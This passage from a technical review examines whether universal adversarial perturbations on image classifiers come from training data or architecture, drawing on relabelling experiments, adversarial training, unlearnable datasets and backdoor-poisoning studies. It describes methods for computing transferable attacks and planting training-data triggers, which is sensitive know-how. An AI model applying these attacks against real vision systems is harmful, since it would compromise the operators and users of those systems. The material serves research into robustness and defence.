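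In a linear classifier, subtracting a non-robust feature has the same effect on every image, so the feature gives a universal direction. In a deep network, the response to a pattern can depend on the rest of the image, so exploiting a non-robust feature may require a different perturbation for each image.

### The relabelling test

To find out whether perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the perturbations could teach a network the correct classes:

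1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class at random, such as cat.
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes the classifier answer "cat".
4. Store the perturbed image with the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
5. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and measure its accuracy on clean test images with their correct labels.

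In a stricter version, a fixed rule determines the target class, such as labeling every dog image as a cat. The visible content predicts the label in the new training set, but a network that relies on that content will classify clean dog images as cats and score below chance.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
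| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. Almost none of the new networks' training images had labels a human would call correct, yet the networks could still classify clean images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

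Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they altered another image until the last layer of an already robust network responded to it as it did to the training image. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they used an ordinary network to alter the images instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Changing only the data therefore changed how vulnerable the trained network was.

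Part of the relabelling result may have other explanations. A small perturbation can't reverse a robust feature but can shift it slightly towards the target class, and a network may learn from many such shifts. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that this could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random targets. The version with a fixed rule guards against this, because robust features there point to the wrong class. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unmodified images whose labels were all wrong and found that it still generalised to the original test set. Wrong labels can carry information if they depend on what is in the image, for instance when cats are mislabelled as dogs more often than as trucks.

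Researchers also disagree about how useful non-robust features must be to count as real features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes the stricter standard that a network should be able to learn good general representations from non-robust features alone.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations fool a network without containing any features that another network can learn from. The standard attack, PGD, follows the gradient towards the target class. If planes usually appear against blue sky, this may turn a picture of a dog slightly blue, which is a real feature of plane pictures. To prevent this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same data. Each step of the attack moves the image in the direction

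−(∇L(f, x, target) + average over i of ∇L(fᵢ, x, true class))

where L is the classification loss, f the attacked network and fᵢ the ten others. The first term pushes f towards the target, while the second keeps the other networks on the correct answer. The attacks below all used CIFAR-10. The last two columns come from the relabelling test with a fixed rule, where the "shifted" label is the one that the rule assigns to each class.

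| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Relabelling test, correct label | Relabelling test, shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, at most 8 per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, at most 8 per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, limited length | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, limited length | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

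With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned to assign the shifted labels to the visible content. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such perturbations "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. They are probably the closest thing to perturbations that come from the weights alone.

Even a bug can have a cause in the training data, though. Nakkiran made a set of all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise and gave a tenth of them the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained to 99.9% accuracy on 10,000 of these images gave a different output for almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after one pass over the data, so it apparently became fragile later, while fitting the wrong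 labels. This suggests that the sensitivity came from errors in the training set rather than from a pattern that separates black images from white ones.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result but replied that they had never claimed useful features were the only cause, and that fixing the bugs would still leave the vulnerability that comes from such features. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer to new networks and that new networks learned nothing from them, which supports a link between the two properties. UAPs often transfer between networks, so they are unlikely to be purely bugs of this kind.

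### The relabelling test on UAPs

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with targeted UAPs, using a ResNet-18 and a subset of ImageNet with ten broad classes, such as dog, bird, truck and fungus. They limited each perturbation's length to 6 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 1,530 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, which is somewhat less than the 2,000 allowed in 2016.

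The procedure needed some changes. Computing a separate UAP for every image would have taken too long, so a whole batch of images shared one. A UAP also fails on some images, and Park and colleagues kept only those on which it succeeded. They cut the comparison set of per-image perturbations to the same size, and balanced the classes so that an image's original class gave no information about its new label. The table shows the best accuracy on clean images over several training settings:

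| Data and budget | Trained on per-image perturbations | Trained on UAPs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset, length at most 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet subset, at most 8 per pixel | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, length at most 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Chance accuracy is 10% in every row, so UAPs contain some patterns that help classify real photographs. But the signal is weak. A ResNet-18 with random features exceeds 30% on the ImageNet subset when only its final classifier is trained.

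Between these extremes, Park and colleagues computed perturbations that each had to work on a certain number of images, K:

| K | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The accuracy drops by 17 points as soon as two images share a perturbation, then stays roughly level up to eight images before falling again. A smaller share of the budget for each image does not explain the first drop. When Park and colleagues halved the budget for per-image perturbations, accuracy was 76.6%, slightly higher than with the full budget. Perhaps many non-robust features can be reversed only by a change that fits the particular photograph, so a shared perturbation can't use them.

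Accuracy rose only slightly, from 23.9% to 27.1%, when the images used to compute each UAP all came from one narrow class, such as a single dog breed, rather than one broad class, such as dog.

Accuracies this low make leakage of robust features a serious concern, and Park and colleagues checked for it in several ways, mostly with the limit of 8 per pixel. When they assigned the targets by a fixed rule, accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1%. This is still above chance even though the robust features now indicated the wrong class, so some of the signal must be non-robust.

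They also took networks trained on ordinary data, replaced the final layer with a new classifier, and trained only that classifier on the UAP-marked images. With features from the network that had produced the UAPs, the classifier reached 36.9% accuracy on clean images. It reached 35.0% with features from a copy trained from a different random start, 26.4% with those from a VGG-16, and 22.3% with those from a robust network. Ordinary features therefore pick up more of the signal than robust ones do. But the robust network trails VGG-16 by only four points, so leakage could still explain a good part of the result.

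Park and colleagues also added a UAP to images at increasing strengths. As the strength increased, the ordinary network classified more images as the target class, but a robust network did not respond at any strength they tried. This suggests that the UAP did not rely on features the robust network uses, since that network should otherwise have responded eventually.

The filtering could still leak information about the labels through the photographs themselves. If a "bird" UAP succeeds more often on photographs that contain sky, the images that remain with the label "bird" will show more sky than average, and a network could learn this without using the perturbation. Balancing the original classes doesn't prevent this. Training on the same filtered images and labels with the UAPs removed would measure the effect.

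### Bird heads and shifted patterns

Networks learn less from UAPs than from per-image perturbations, but UAPs look more like their target class. In magnified UAPs, Park and colleagues could make out animal heads, mushrooms and the outlines of cars. The resemblance became obvious only when about 64 or more images shared the perturbation, by which point accuracy in the relabelling test had collapsed.

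To see whether the network responds to these shapes, they cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels out of each UAP and tested each patch alone. For UAPs with limited length, they first scaled all patches to the same length so that stronger patches wouldn't have an advantage. The patches that sent the most images to the target class were also the ones a person could most easily recognise as that class. Under a per-pixel limit, replacing weak patches with copies of the best ones lowered the success rate, so the weak patches also contribute.

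These faint heads fit a suggestion in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) that many non-robust features may respond to small but highly predictive parts of an object, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to patterns that mean nothing to people. Such a feature could be both recognisable and easy to reverse.

Park and colleagues also tested what happens when perturbations are shifted across the image in steps of four pixels, wrapping around at the edges. Per-image perturbations fell to the chance level of 10% after a shift of more than eight pixels, but UAPs still worked to some extent. They argue that a UAP works on both a photograph and a shifted copy of it, since the copy is also a plausible photograph. If shifting the whole input doesn't affect the network much, then shifting the UAP over a fixed photograph must work too. This argument requires both data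 in which objects can appear anywhere and a network that tolerates shifts, which convolution encourages, so the data alone can't explain this property.

It also casts doubt on whether nearly perpendicular UAPs, like those of 2016, are really varied. Park and colleagues found that UAPs for the same target looked alike even when the team tried to make them differ. The recognisable shapes were mostly just rearranged. Two UAPs that contain the same bird's head in different places can be perpendicular as lists of pixel values and still exploit the same feature.

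### Two meanings of "feature"

These results seem to contradict *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a shorter version of the study that compared the logits of photographs, perturbations and their sums. The paper presents its conclusion as an extension of the work of Ilyas and colleagues, but the two groups use the word "feature" differently. Benz and colleagues call a perturbation a feature if the network responds to it strongly whatever the background, while Ilyas and colleagues require a feature to predict the labels of real data.

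The perturbations rank in opposite orders under the two definitions. UAPs dominate the logits, but a new network learns little about real photographs from them. It learns far more from per-image perturbations, which Benz and colleagues describe as behaving like noise.

Both findings can therefore be right. Logit correlations measure how a trained network reacts and can't show why it learned to react that way. The relabelling test is better evidence about the data, because its result depends on whether the pattern occurs in real images of the class.

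The short paper adds evidence that the pattern for the target class is stored in the network and doesn't come from the attack images. With UAPs computed on ImageNet photographs, VGG-16 classified 75.0% of images as the target class, averaged over eight target classes. With UAPs computed on photographs from COCO, Pascal VOC and the scene dataset Places365, the rates were 75.1%, 74.7% and 73.4%. The differences were somewhat larger on AlexNet, where the rates ranged from 42.6% to 48.6%.

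### Training on perturbed images

More direct evidence comes from training the same architecture differently. Adversarial training replaces the training images with versions perturbed against the current network and keeps the correct labels. In the example with two measurements, an attacker with a budget of 0.2 makes the faint measurement misleading, so the best model under adversarial training gives it no weight.

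In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST classifier with an adversarially trained one. For each network, they repeated the subspace test of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues by drawing random perturbations from the span of the first five singular vectors of that network's single-image perturbations. These random perturbations fooled the ordinary network 36% of the time on average and the adversarially trained network 1.7% of the time.

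The low rate alone could mean that the second network is harder to fool in any direction. However, the singular values of its perturbations also fell off more slowly, which suggests that its images share fewer vulnerable directions. Its boundaries were also less flat. A flat surface fitted the boundary well for none of the 81 pairs of digits, compared with 38 for the ordinary network. Adversarially trained networks still have UAPs if the budget is large enough, so Gupta and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a single vector can't fool such a network often.

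Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, measured how much accuracy a network has to lose to resist universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs). An attacker who can choose a new perturbation for every image can do at least as much damage as one who must use the same perturbation for all of them. Adversarial training therefore also protects against UAPs, but it sacrifices accuracy by preparing the network for a stronger attacker than necessary. Shared adversarial training divides each batch into groups of, for example, 64 images and computes one perturbation per group. This takes no more computation than ordinary adversarial training, and the shared perturbations are closer to universal ones.

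They then searched for the smallest limit per pixel at which a new UAP makes the network misclassify 75% of images:

| Data | Ordinary training | Shared training, no loss of accuracy | Shared training, small loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.9 | 22.7 | 44.1 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 8.4 | 15.0 | 25.6 |

Accuracy fell from 93.3% to about 90% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.6% to 72.7% on the ImageNet classes. Ordinary adversarial training did almost as well on CIFAR-10, with perturbation limits about 5 lower at the same accuracy. At a limit of 25 or 44, the perturbation is clearly visible. Successful UAPs also spread the images over more classes than before, so the tendency towards one dominant class was weaker.

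On street scenes, shared training made the network more robust to UAPs than adversarial training did, but less robust to single-image perturbations. The network labels every pixel, and the attacker tries to make it output the labels of a different, chosen scene. To do this, a UAP needed a limit of about 20 against the ordinary network, 62.5 after adversarial training and 111.7 after shared training. A single-image perturbation needed 11 after adversarial training but only 5.9 after shared training. Mummadi and colleagues explain that a single-image perturbation can erase what is in the photograph, for example by weakening the edges of windowsills. A UAP can't do this because the same perturbation has to work on every photograph, and the edges are in different places in each, so it has to add structure from the target scene. This may also partly explain why UAPs look more like their targets.

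### Photographs with the wrong texture

Adversarial training changes which features a network relies on as well as how strongly it reacts. Ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, and *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that adversarial training reduced this bias by a factor of about 2.7. If UAPs work by adding false textures, any training that discourages reliance on texture might stop them.

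Stylized-ImageNet makes it possible to test this. As *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) describes, its creators gave each ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that the shapes remain but the original textures disappear. Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, computed UAPs for versions of ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures, on stylised pictures, or on both. With the usual limit of 10 per pixel, they measured the share of ordinary ImageNet pictures that each network misclassified:

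| UAP computed on | Network trained on ordinary pictures | Network trained on both | Network trained on stylised pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No UAP | 23.9% | 25.4% | 39.8% |
| Ordinary pictures | 92.5% | 63.3% | 48.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 91.7% | 70.0% |
| Stylised pictures | 56.5% | 69.9% | 92.4% |

Each network was about equally vulnerable to its own UAP. The measured rates may be slightly high, because Co and colleagues computed the UAPs on the same validation pictures they used for testing. But the ordinary network's UAP raised the stylised network's error rate by less than nine percentage points. The same UAP made VGG-19 misclassify 68.2% of pictures and DenseNet-121 misclassify 59.3%, despite their different architectures, because they too were trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Co and colleagues conclude that stylised training replaces one set of vulnerable features with another,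 and that the training data largely determines which features these are.

A fourth ResNet-50, trained on both kinds of picture and then further on ordinary ones, supports this. Its UAP fooled the ordinary network on 85.4% of pictures and the stylised one on 49.3%, almost the same pattern as for a network trained without stylised pictures. The extra training apparently brought back the old sensitivity.

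Stylised pictures may help more against perturbations computed for single images. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) found that a ResNet-50 trained on both stylised and ordinary pictures withstood PGD attacks better than one trained on ordinary pictures alone.

### Patterns planted in the training set

The clearest way to show that data can create a universal direction is to add one to the data. Some researchers do this to protect images from unauthorised use. They add faint noise to a dataset so that a network trained on it performs badly on clean images. They call the altered images unlearnable examples. In the simplest version, every image in a class gets the same noise pattern.

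In the example with two measurements, suppose the faint one has a mean of 0 in both classes. The classifier then gives it a weight of 0, so changing the measurement has no effect. If someone adds 0.1 to it in every cat image and subtracts 0.1 in every dog image, its weight becomes 10. The architecture and the rest of the data are the same, but now a change of 0.2 in that measurement outweighs everything else in the average cat image.

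*Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) describes a test of whether real networks behave this way, which adds the planted patterns to clean test images. If a network has learned only the patterns, its accuracy should be 100% when each image gets the pattern for its true class, 0% when it gets the pattern for another class, and at chance when the pattern is random. The study reports that networks do learn the planted patterns as shortcuts. A pattern that determines the predicted class of almost any image is by definition a targeted UAP.

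The planted pattern doesn't have to exploit an existing weakness. *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (2026) describes several methods that construct the pattern without using a network's gradients. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) constructs it using only linear classifiers. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) found that changing a single pixel can be enough, although that change is much larger than a UAP's budget allows. In such cases, the sensitivity is very unlikely to have been in the architecture already. However, planted patterns are far more regular than anything in ordinary photographs, so these results show that training data can make a network sensitive to a pattern, but not how often natural data does so.

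The 23.2% that Park and colleagues measured may also have another explanation. A training set in which all images labelled "bird" carry similar UAPs resembles an unlearnable dataset. A network could learn to recognise the repeated pattern and ignore whatever that pattern has in common with real birds. The network's accuracy on clean images would then be low even if the UAPs contained plenty of useful signal. Park and colleagues found that using more distinct UAPs helped only marginally, but this doesn't rule the explanation out, because UAPs for the same target look alike. The drop at K = 2 is harder to explain this way, since each perturbation then appears on only two images.

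In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small square, to a small part of the training images and labels them as a target class. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) explains that a sufficiently flexible network learns from both the clean and the altered images, so it classifies clean images normally and switches to the target class when the trigger appears. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) changed only 0.15% of the ImageNet training data, about two images per class, and could then make the network classify images as any of the 1,000 classes. *IU* (2026) extends the idea from visible triggers to imperceptible ones.

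Some backdoor triggers work partly because of a weakness the network already has. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) uses UAPs as triggers, on the argument that strengthening an existing weakness is easier than planting a new one. To separate the effect of that weakness from what training on the trigger adds, one has to test the trigger on a network that never trained on it. Wang and Zhao argue in *BackWeak* (2025) that several earlier backdoor studies skipped this check, and that much of their reported success may come from triggers that act as ordinary adversarial perturbations.

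Wang and Zhao instead require a weak trigger that raises the share of images a clean network assigns to the target class by no more than about ten percentage points. They then train that network a little further, at a very small learning rate, on images with the trigger and the target label. In their experiments, the trigger becomes highly effective and the network remains accurate on clean images. Because they compute the trigger from the clean network, this training may amplify a slight sensitivity that was already there. The sensitivity also passes to smaller networks of other designs that learn by imitating the altered network's outputs, even when their training images don't contain the trigger.

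## Changing the data or the model one at a time

Two UAP experiments can differ in the network's training data, its architecture, its random initial weights, the images used to compute the perturbation, and the images used to test it. Few experiments change only one of these, since most researchers wanted to measure how well an attack works rather than find out what causes it.

### New attack images, same network

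The attack images are the easiest factor to isolate, because the network doesn't change at all. Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images*, computed targeted UAPs for five ImageNet networks, using photographs from ImageNet or from one of three other datasets. The table shows the share of predictions that changed, averaged over eight target classes:

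| Network | ImageNet | COCO | Pascal VOC | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.9% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 77.7% | 76.8% | 76.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG-16 | 92.5% | 92.2% | 92.2% | 92.1% |
| VGG-19 | 91.6% | 91.6% | 90.5% | 91.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 80.8% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 78.0% |

No proxy dataset lowered the result by more than three percentage points. For a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures in 100 classes), photographs from COCO gave a slightly better result than CIFAR-100's own pictures (90.8% against 89.4%).

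The attack images affect which class the model predicts more than how often its predictions change. On VGG-19, the UAP targeting the class "fig" changed 93.4% of predictions when computed from ImageNet photographs and 94.3% when computed from Places365. But the ImageNet version made the model classify 74.4% of images as "fig", compared with only 24.3% for the Places365 version.

The dominant patterns of Ye and colleagues behave similarly. Switching from ImageNet to COCO photographs changed the dominant class on two of the four networks. Repeated runs in the same setting gave a stable dominant class, so the change probably came from the images. The fooling rate stayed within one percentage point on every network except DenseNet-121, where it fell from 95.6% to 91.1%. With artificial pictures of only four kinds of object, the pattern for DenseNet-121 still had a fooling rate of 80.6%, but it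 moved only 28.1% of images into its own class, "borzoi".

Proxy photographs work less well than photographs from the training dataset when the attacker has only a few. Zhang, Benz and colleagues reached a fooling rate of 87.1% on VGG-16 with ten ImageNet photographs, compared with 41.9% with ten from Places365. With 100 of each, the rates were 92.3% and 78.2%, and with 1,000 they differed by less than one percentage point. An attacker can therefore make up for not having the training dataset by using more unrelated photographs.

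The effect of changing the data also depends on the algorithm. When Mopuri and Garg ran the 2016 algorithm with photographs from Places-205, a dataset of 205 kinds of scene, it fooled the ImageNet-trained CaffeNet on 73.1% of images and GoogLeNet on only 28.2%. The original rates, with ImageNet photographs, were 93.3% and 78.9%. They conclude that perturbations computed from data are strongly tied to the target dataset. This is true of the 2016 algorithm, but when Zhang, Benz and colleagues used a similar set of scenes with a different algorithm, the fooling rate on GoogLeNet barely fell. The 2016 algorithm adds up the shortest steps across the boundaries near its attack images, so its result depends on where those images lie. An algorithm whose loss pushes every image towards the same class probably depends less on their location.

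Computing a targeted UAP does seem to require some realistic background. When Zhang, Benz and colleagues used blank white images to compute a "sea lion" UAP for VGG-19, the network classified the perturbation alone as a sea lion, but it classified only 0.1% of photographs as sea lions when the perturbation was added to them. With Gaussian noise as the background, the network classified the perturbation alone as a zebra.

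These comparisons show that an attacker doesn't need anything found only in the training photographs. Because the networks themselves never changed, the comparisons can't establish what causes the sensitivity.

### New training data, same architecture

To learn about the cause, one has to change the training data. Mopuri and Garg took perturbations computed on ImageNet networks and tested them on networks of the same architectures trained on Places-205. They report only how far each fooling rate moved, in percentage points:

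| Perturbation | CaffeNet | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 algorithm, with ImageNet photographs | 30.1 | 18.9 | 24.5 |
| Mopuri and Garg, without images | 18.6 | 4.0 | 6.1 |

The figures are absolute differences, so a rate could have risen or fallen. If the perturbation for GoogLeNet started at its published rate of 78.9%, it must have become less effective, because a rise of 24.5 points would take it above 100%. It would then have fooled the Places-205 version of GoogLeNet about 54% of the time. The rate for the image-free perturbation could have gone from 56.4% to either 50% or 63%.

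Mopuri and Garg argue that their perturbations lose less effectiveness after the change because they were made without a dataset, but those perturbations also started with a lower fooling rate. On CaffeNet, the 2016 perturbation's rate would have fallen from 93.3% to about 63%, and the image-free one's from 80.9% to about 62%. Using photographs gave the attacker an advantage on the original network, but it almost disappeared on the new one.

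Several other things changed along with the training data. The test images were 20,500 photographs of scenes, the number of classes fell from 1,000 to 205, and the Places-205 counterpart of CaffeNet was the slightly different AlexNet. These changes may have a large effect. The image-free perturbations that Mopuri and Garg computed directly on the Places-205 networks fooled GoogLeNet on 78.1% of images, compared with 56.4% for the ImageNet version. The architecture and the attack were the same, so the architecture alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a network is. The difference of about 22 percentage points could come from the training photographs, the classes or the test photographs.

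The transfer results show that a UAP doesn't depend entirely on features peculiar to ImageNet, because more than half of its effect can remain on a network trained on another dataset. But Places-205 also consists of ordinary photographs, with similar edges and textures. The networks also started from different random weights, and that difference alone can substantially weaken a UAP's effect.

### New weights, same training data

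In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a UAP for each of six ImageNet networks, which differ in their architecture and training runs, and tested each UAP on all six. The UAPs had an average fooling rate of 84% on the networks they were computed for. The average was 73% between similar networks (VGG-16 and VGG-19, which differ mainly in depth, and the shallow networks VGG-F and CaffeNet) and 49% between all other pairs.

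Networks with similar designs therefore share more of their weakness, which suggests that architecture has some influence. But even between dissimilar designs, a UAP worked about five times as often as random noise usually does.

The loss from changing the architecture should be compared with the loss from changing only the random start. Tsuzuku and Sato give a rough estimate of the second, because they tested the published 2016 UAPs on networks they had trained themselves. Retraining the same architecture on the same dataset lowered the fooling rate by at least 33 points on GoogLeNet and 13 on VGG-16. Switching the dataset to Places-205 changed the rates by 24.5 and 18.9 points. Mopuri and Garg attribute this effect to the data, but all of it could come from having trained the network separately.

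Park and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of this kind, using two ResNet-18s trained on the same ten-class subset of ImageNet from different random initialisations. They computed targeted perturbations on one network, kept only the images on which these succeeded, and counted how often the other network also chose the target class. UAPs transferred less often than perturbations computed for single images for all ten target classes. A VGG-16 trained on the same data gave the same result.

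Park and colleagues conclude that networks share the features behind UAPs less than those behind ordinary adversarial perturbations. Another possibility is that the UAPs were weaker. A perturbation made for one image can push that image far into the target class, while a UAP may only just succeed on many of its images. A slightly different decision boundary in the second network would then make the UAP fail more often. An experiment in their appendix fits this explanation, since amplifying a UAP also made it more effective on a separately trained network. The second network does respond to the pattern, but it may need a larger perturbation.

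Transfer also depends on which network the attacker starts from. The edge-like perturbation that Khrulkov and Oseledets computed from VGG-19 fooled other networks more often than those networks' own perturbations did, but the one from ResNet-50 fooled the two VGG networks on 38% and 39% of images. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared the activations of 20 convolutional networks and found that the first layers were the most alike. This offers some support for the idea that networks share similar edge detectors. But early layers could be alike because of convolution or because of the training images, so the finding doesn't settle the cause either.

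### Varying the weights during the search

If a perturbation loses so much on a retrained network, it may be partly fitted to accidents of one set of weights. An attacker can try to prevent this by changing the weights slightly while computing the perturbation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, call their version of this idea DM-UAP. For each batch of 125 photographs, it works as follows:

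1. Start from the trained weights and take ten small steps that make the network more confident in its original answers, staying within a set distance of the trained weights.
2. Take ten steps that change the photographs so that the altered network becomes still more confident.
3. Adjust the UAP so that it raises the altered network's loss on the altered photographs.
4. Discard the altered weights and photographs, and start the next batch from the originals.

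The permitted changes grow over 20 passes through the photographs, so the perturbation has to work against increasingly resistant versions of the network. The table compares DM-UAP with SGA, which keeps the weights fixed, when both use 500 ImageNet photographs. Each column heading is the network used to compute the UAP.

| Fooling rate | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
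| SGA, same network | 94.9% | 68.1% | 92.6% | 90.9% | 43.0% |
| DM-UAP, same network | 96.1% | 88.1% | 96.8% | 96.6% | 83.9% |
| SGA, average of the other four | 41.9% | 51.8% | 50.5% | 51.7% | 43.3% |
| DM-UAP, average of the other four | 50.9% | 65.0% | 57.1% | 57.8% | 66.0% |

The gain averages 12.1 points over all 25 combinations of networks. With 10,000 photographs it shrinks to 2.8 points, and the average on the attacked networks themselves rises only from 94.98% to 95.92%. Varying the weights and pictures therefore helps most when photographs are scarce.

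Part of the gain could come from the optimiser, since DM-UAP adjusts the step size for each pixel and SGA doesn't. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested their method with only the weights varying and with only the photographs varying, and varying both did better than varying either alone at every setting they tried. The order also mattered, since alternating single steps on the weights and the photographs gave worse results than varying neither.

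DM-UAP also changes which networks appear to share weaknesses. With the 2016 algorithm, the UAP from VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on 63.4% of images, and the UAP from ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 47.0%. With DM-UAP and 10,000 photographs, the rates were 50.0% from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 and 81.5% from ResNet-152 to VGG-16. A low transfer rate can therefore mean that the algorithm missed a weakness the networks share.

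DM-UAP varies both weights and data, but it doesn't test either possible cause. The altered weights all lie close to those of one trained network, so they keep what that network learned from ImageNet. The altered images are used to compute the perturbation, not to train the network. The method's gains show that perturbations computed in the usual way contain details specific to one set of weights and a few photographs.

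### Shared layers, new task

The reverse comparison keeps most of a network's weights and changes its task. Ye and colleagues retrained only the final layers of VGG-19 for CIFAR-10, and the old dominant pattern still worked. At the output of the convolutional layers, the response to a perturbed CIFAR-10 image had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the response to the pattern alone.

The experiment kept the convolutional weights learned from ImageNet unchanged, so it can't show whether ImageNet or the convolutional design made them sensitive.

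Medical networks built from networks already trained on ordinary photographs have a similar weakness. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, computed UAPs for such networks using only natural images and found that these UAPs could be used for both targeted and untargeted attacks. An attacker therefore doesn't need private patient data. But the networks' weights were first trained on natural images, so the attack doesn't use an entirely new kind of data.

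### Copies and independently trained networks

In a model extraction attack, someone sends inputs to another person's model, records its answers, and trains a copy on them. In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), Peng, Li and colleagues use UAPs to detect such copies. They compute a UAP on the original model, add it to 100 images, and record how a suspect model's outputs change. They train a separate network on examples of copies and independent models to turn this record into a similarity score.

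The independent models make this comparison useful. Peng and colleagues trained the original on half of a dataset, and each independent model on an equally large sample of the same dataset that overlapped with the original's half. The independent models learned from the true labels. Both they and the copies had different architectures from the original. For CIFAR-10, the original was a ResNet-18, and each group contained ten ResNet-34, ten VGG-16, ten GoogLeNet and ten DenseNet-121 networks.

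On CIFAR-10, the copies had an average similarity of 0.99 to the original for every architecture, while the averages for independent models ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the averages were 0.73 to 0.82 for copies and 0.24 to 0.29 for independent models. Architecture can't explain the gap, because both groups used the same four architectures.

Peng and colleagues also trained 20 independent models on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and varied the proportion of training pictures shared with the original model from 0 to 90%. The overlap did not make the independent models harder to tell apart from the copies. So the response to a UAP seems to depend little on which particular pictures a network was trained on.

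The copies received only the original model's answers, not its weights or architecture, but those answers were apparently enough to pass on much of its response to the UAP. Networks can similarly pick up a backdoor by imitating another network's outputs. However, some of the queries were synthetic images crafted to extract the model, which may reveal more about its decision boundaries than ordinary photographs would.

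Peng and colleagues trained the scoring network to push the two groups apart, so its similarity scores are not fooling rates, and a score of 0.05 doesn't mean that the UAP has no effect on an independent model. They also compared UAPs more directly on FashionMNIST, by computing many for each model and measuring how they were distributed over the main directions of the original model's UAPs. The difference was smaller in this comparison, with a mismatch three times as large for independent models as for copies. Their statement that the UAP subspaces of independently trained models are "independent" is therefore too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with UAPs that transfer to other networks half of the time. The study does show that a dataset and a task don't fully determine a network's UAPs, because separately trained models have recognisably different ones.

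### The missing combination

Most of these changes can be compared only for the 2016 UAPs for GoogLeNet and VGG-16. The Places-205 figures below are based on the assumptions that Mopuri and Garg's starting fooling rates match the published ones and that both rates fell.

| Network tested | GoogLeNet's UAP | VGG-16's UAP |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked network | 78.9% | 78.3% |
| Same architecture, trained again on ImageNet | at most 45.5% | at most 64.8% |
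| Other architectures, trained on ImageNet | 39% to 46% | 56% to 73% |
| Same architecture, trained on Places-205 | about 54% | about 59% |
| Other architectures, trained on Places-205 | no result | no result |

Most of the drop in a UAP's effect occurs when it is applied to a network other than the one it was computed for. Also changing the dataset or the architecture makes little further difference. The UAP still changes roughly half of all predictions, and this remaining effect can't depend on one particular set of weights. It must come from something all these networks share, and they share both convolution and training on ordinary photographs.

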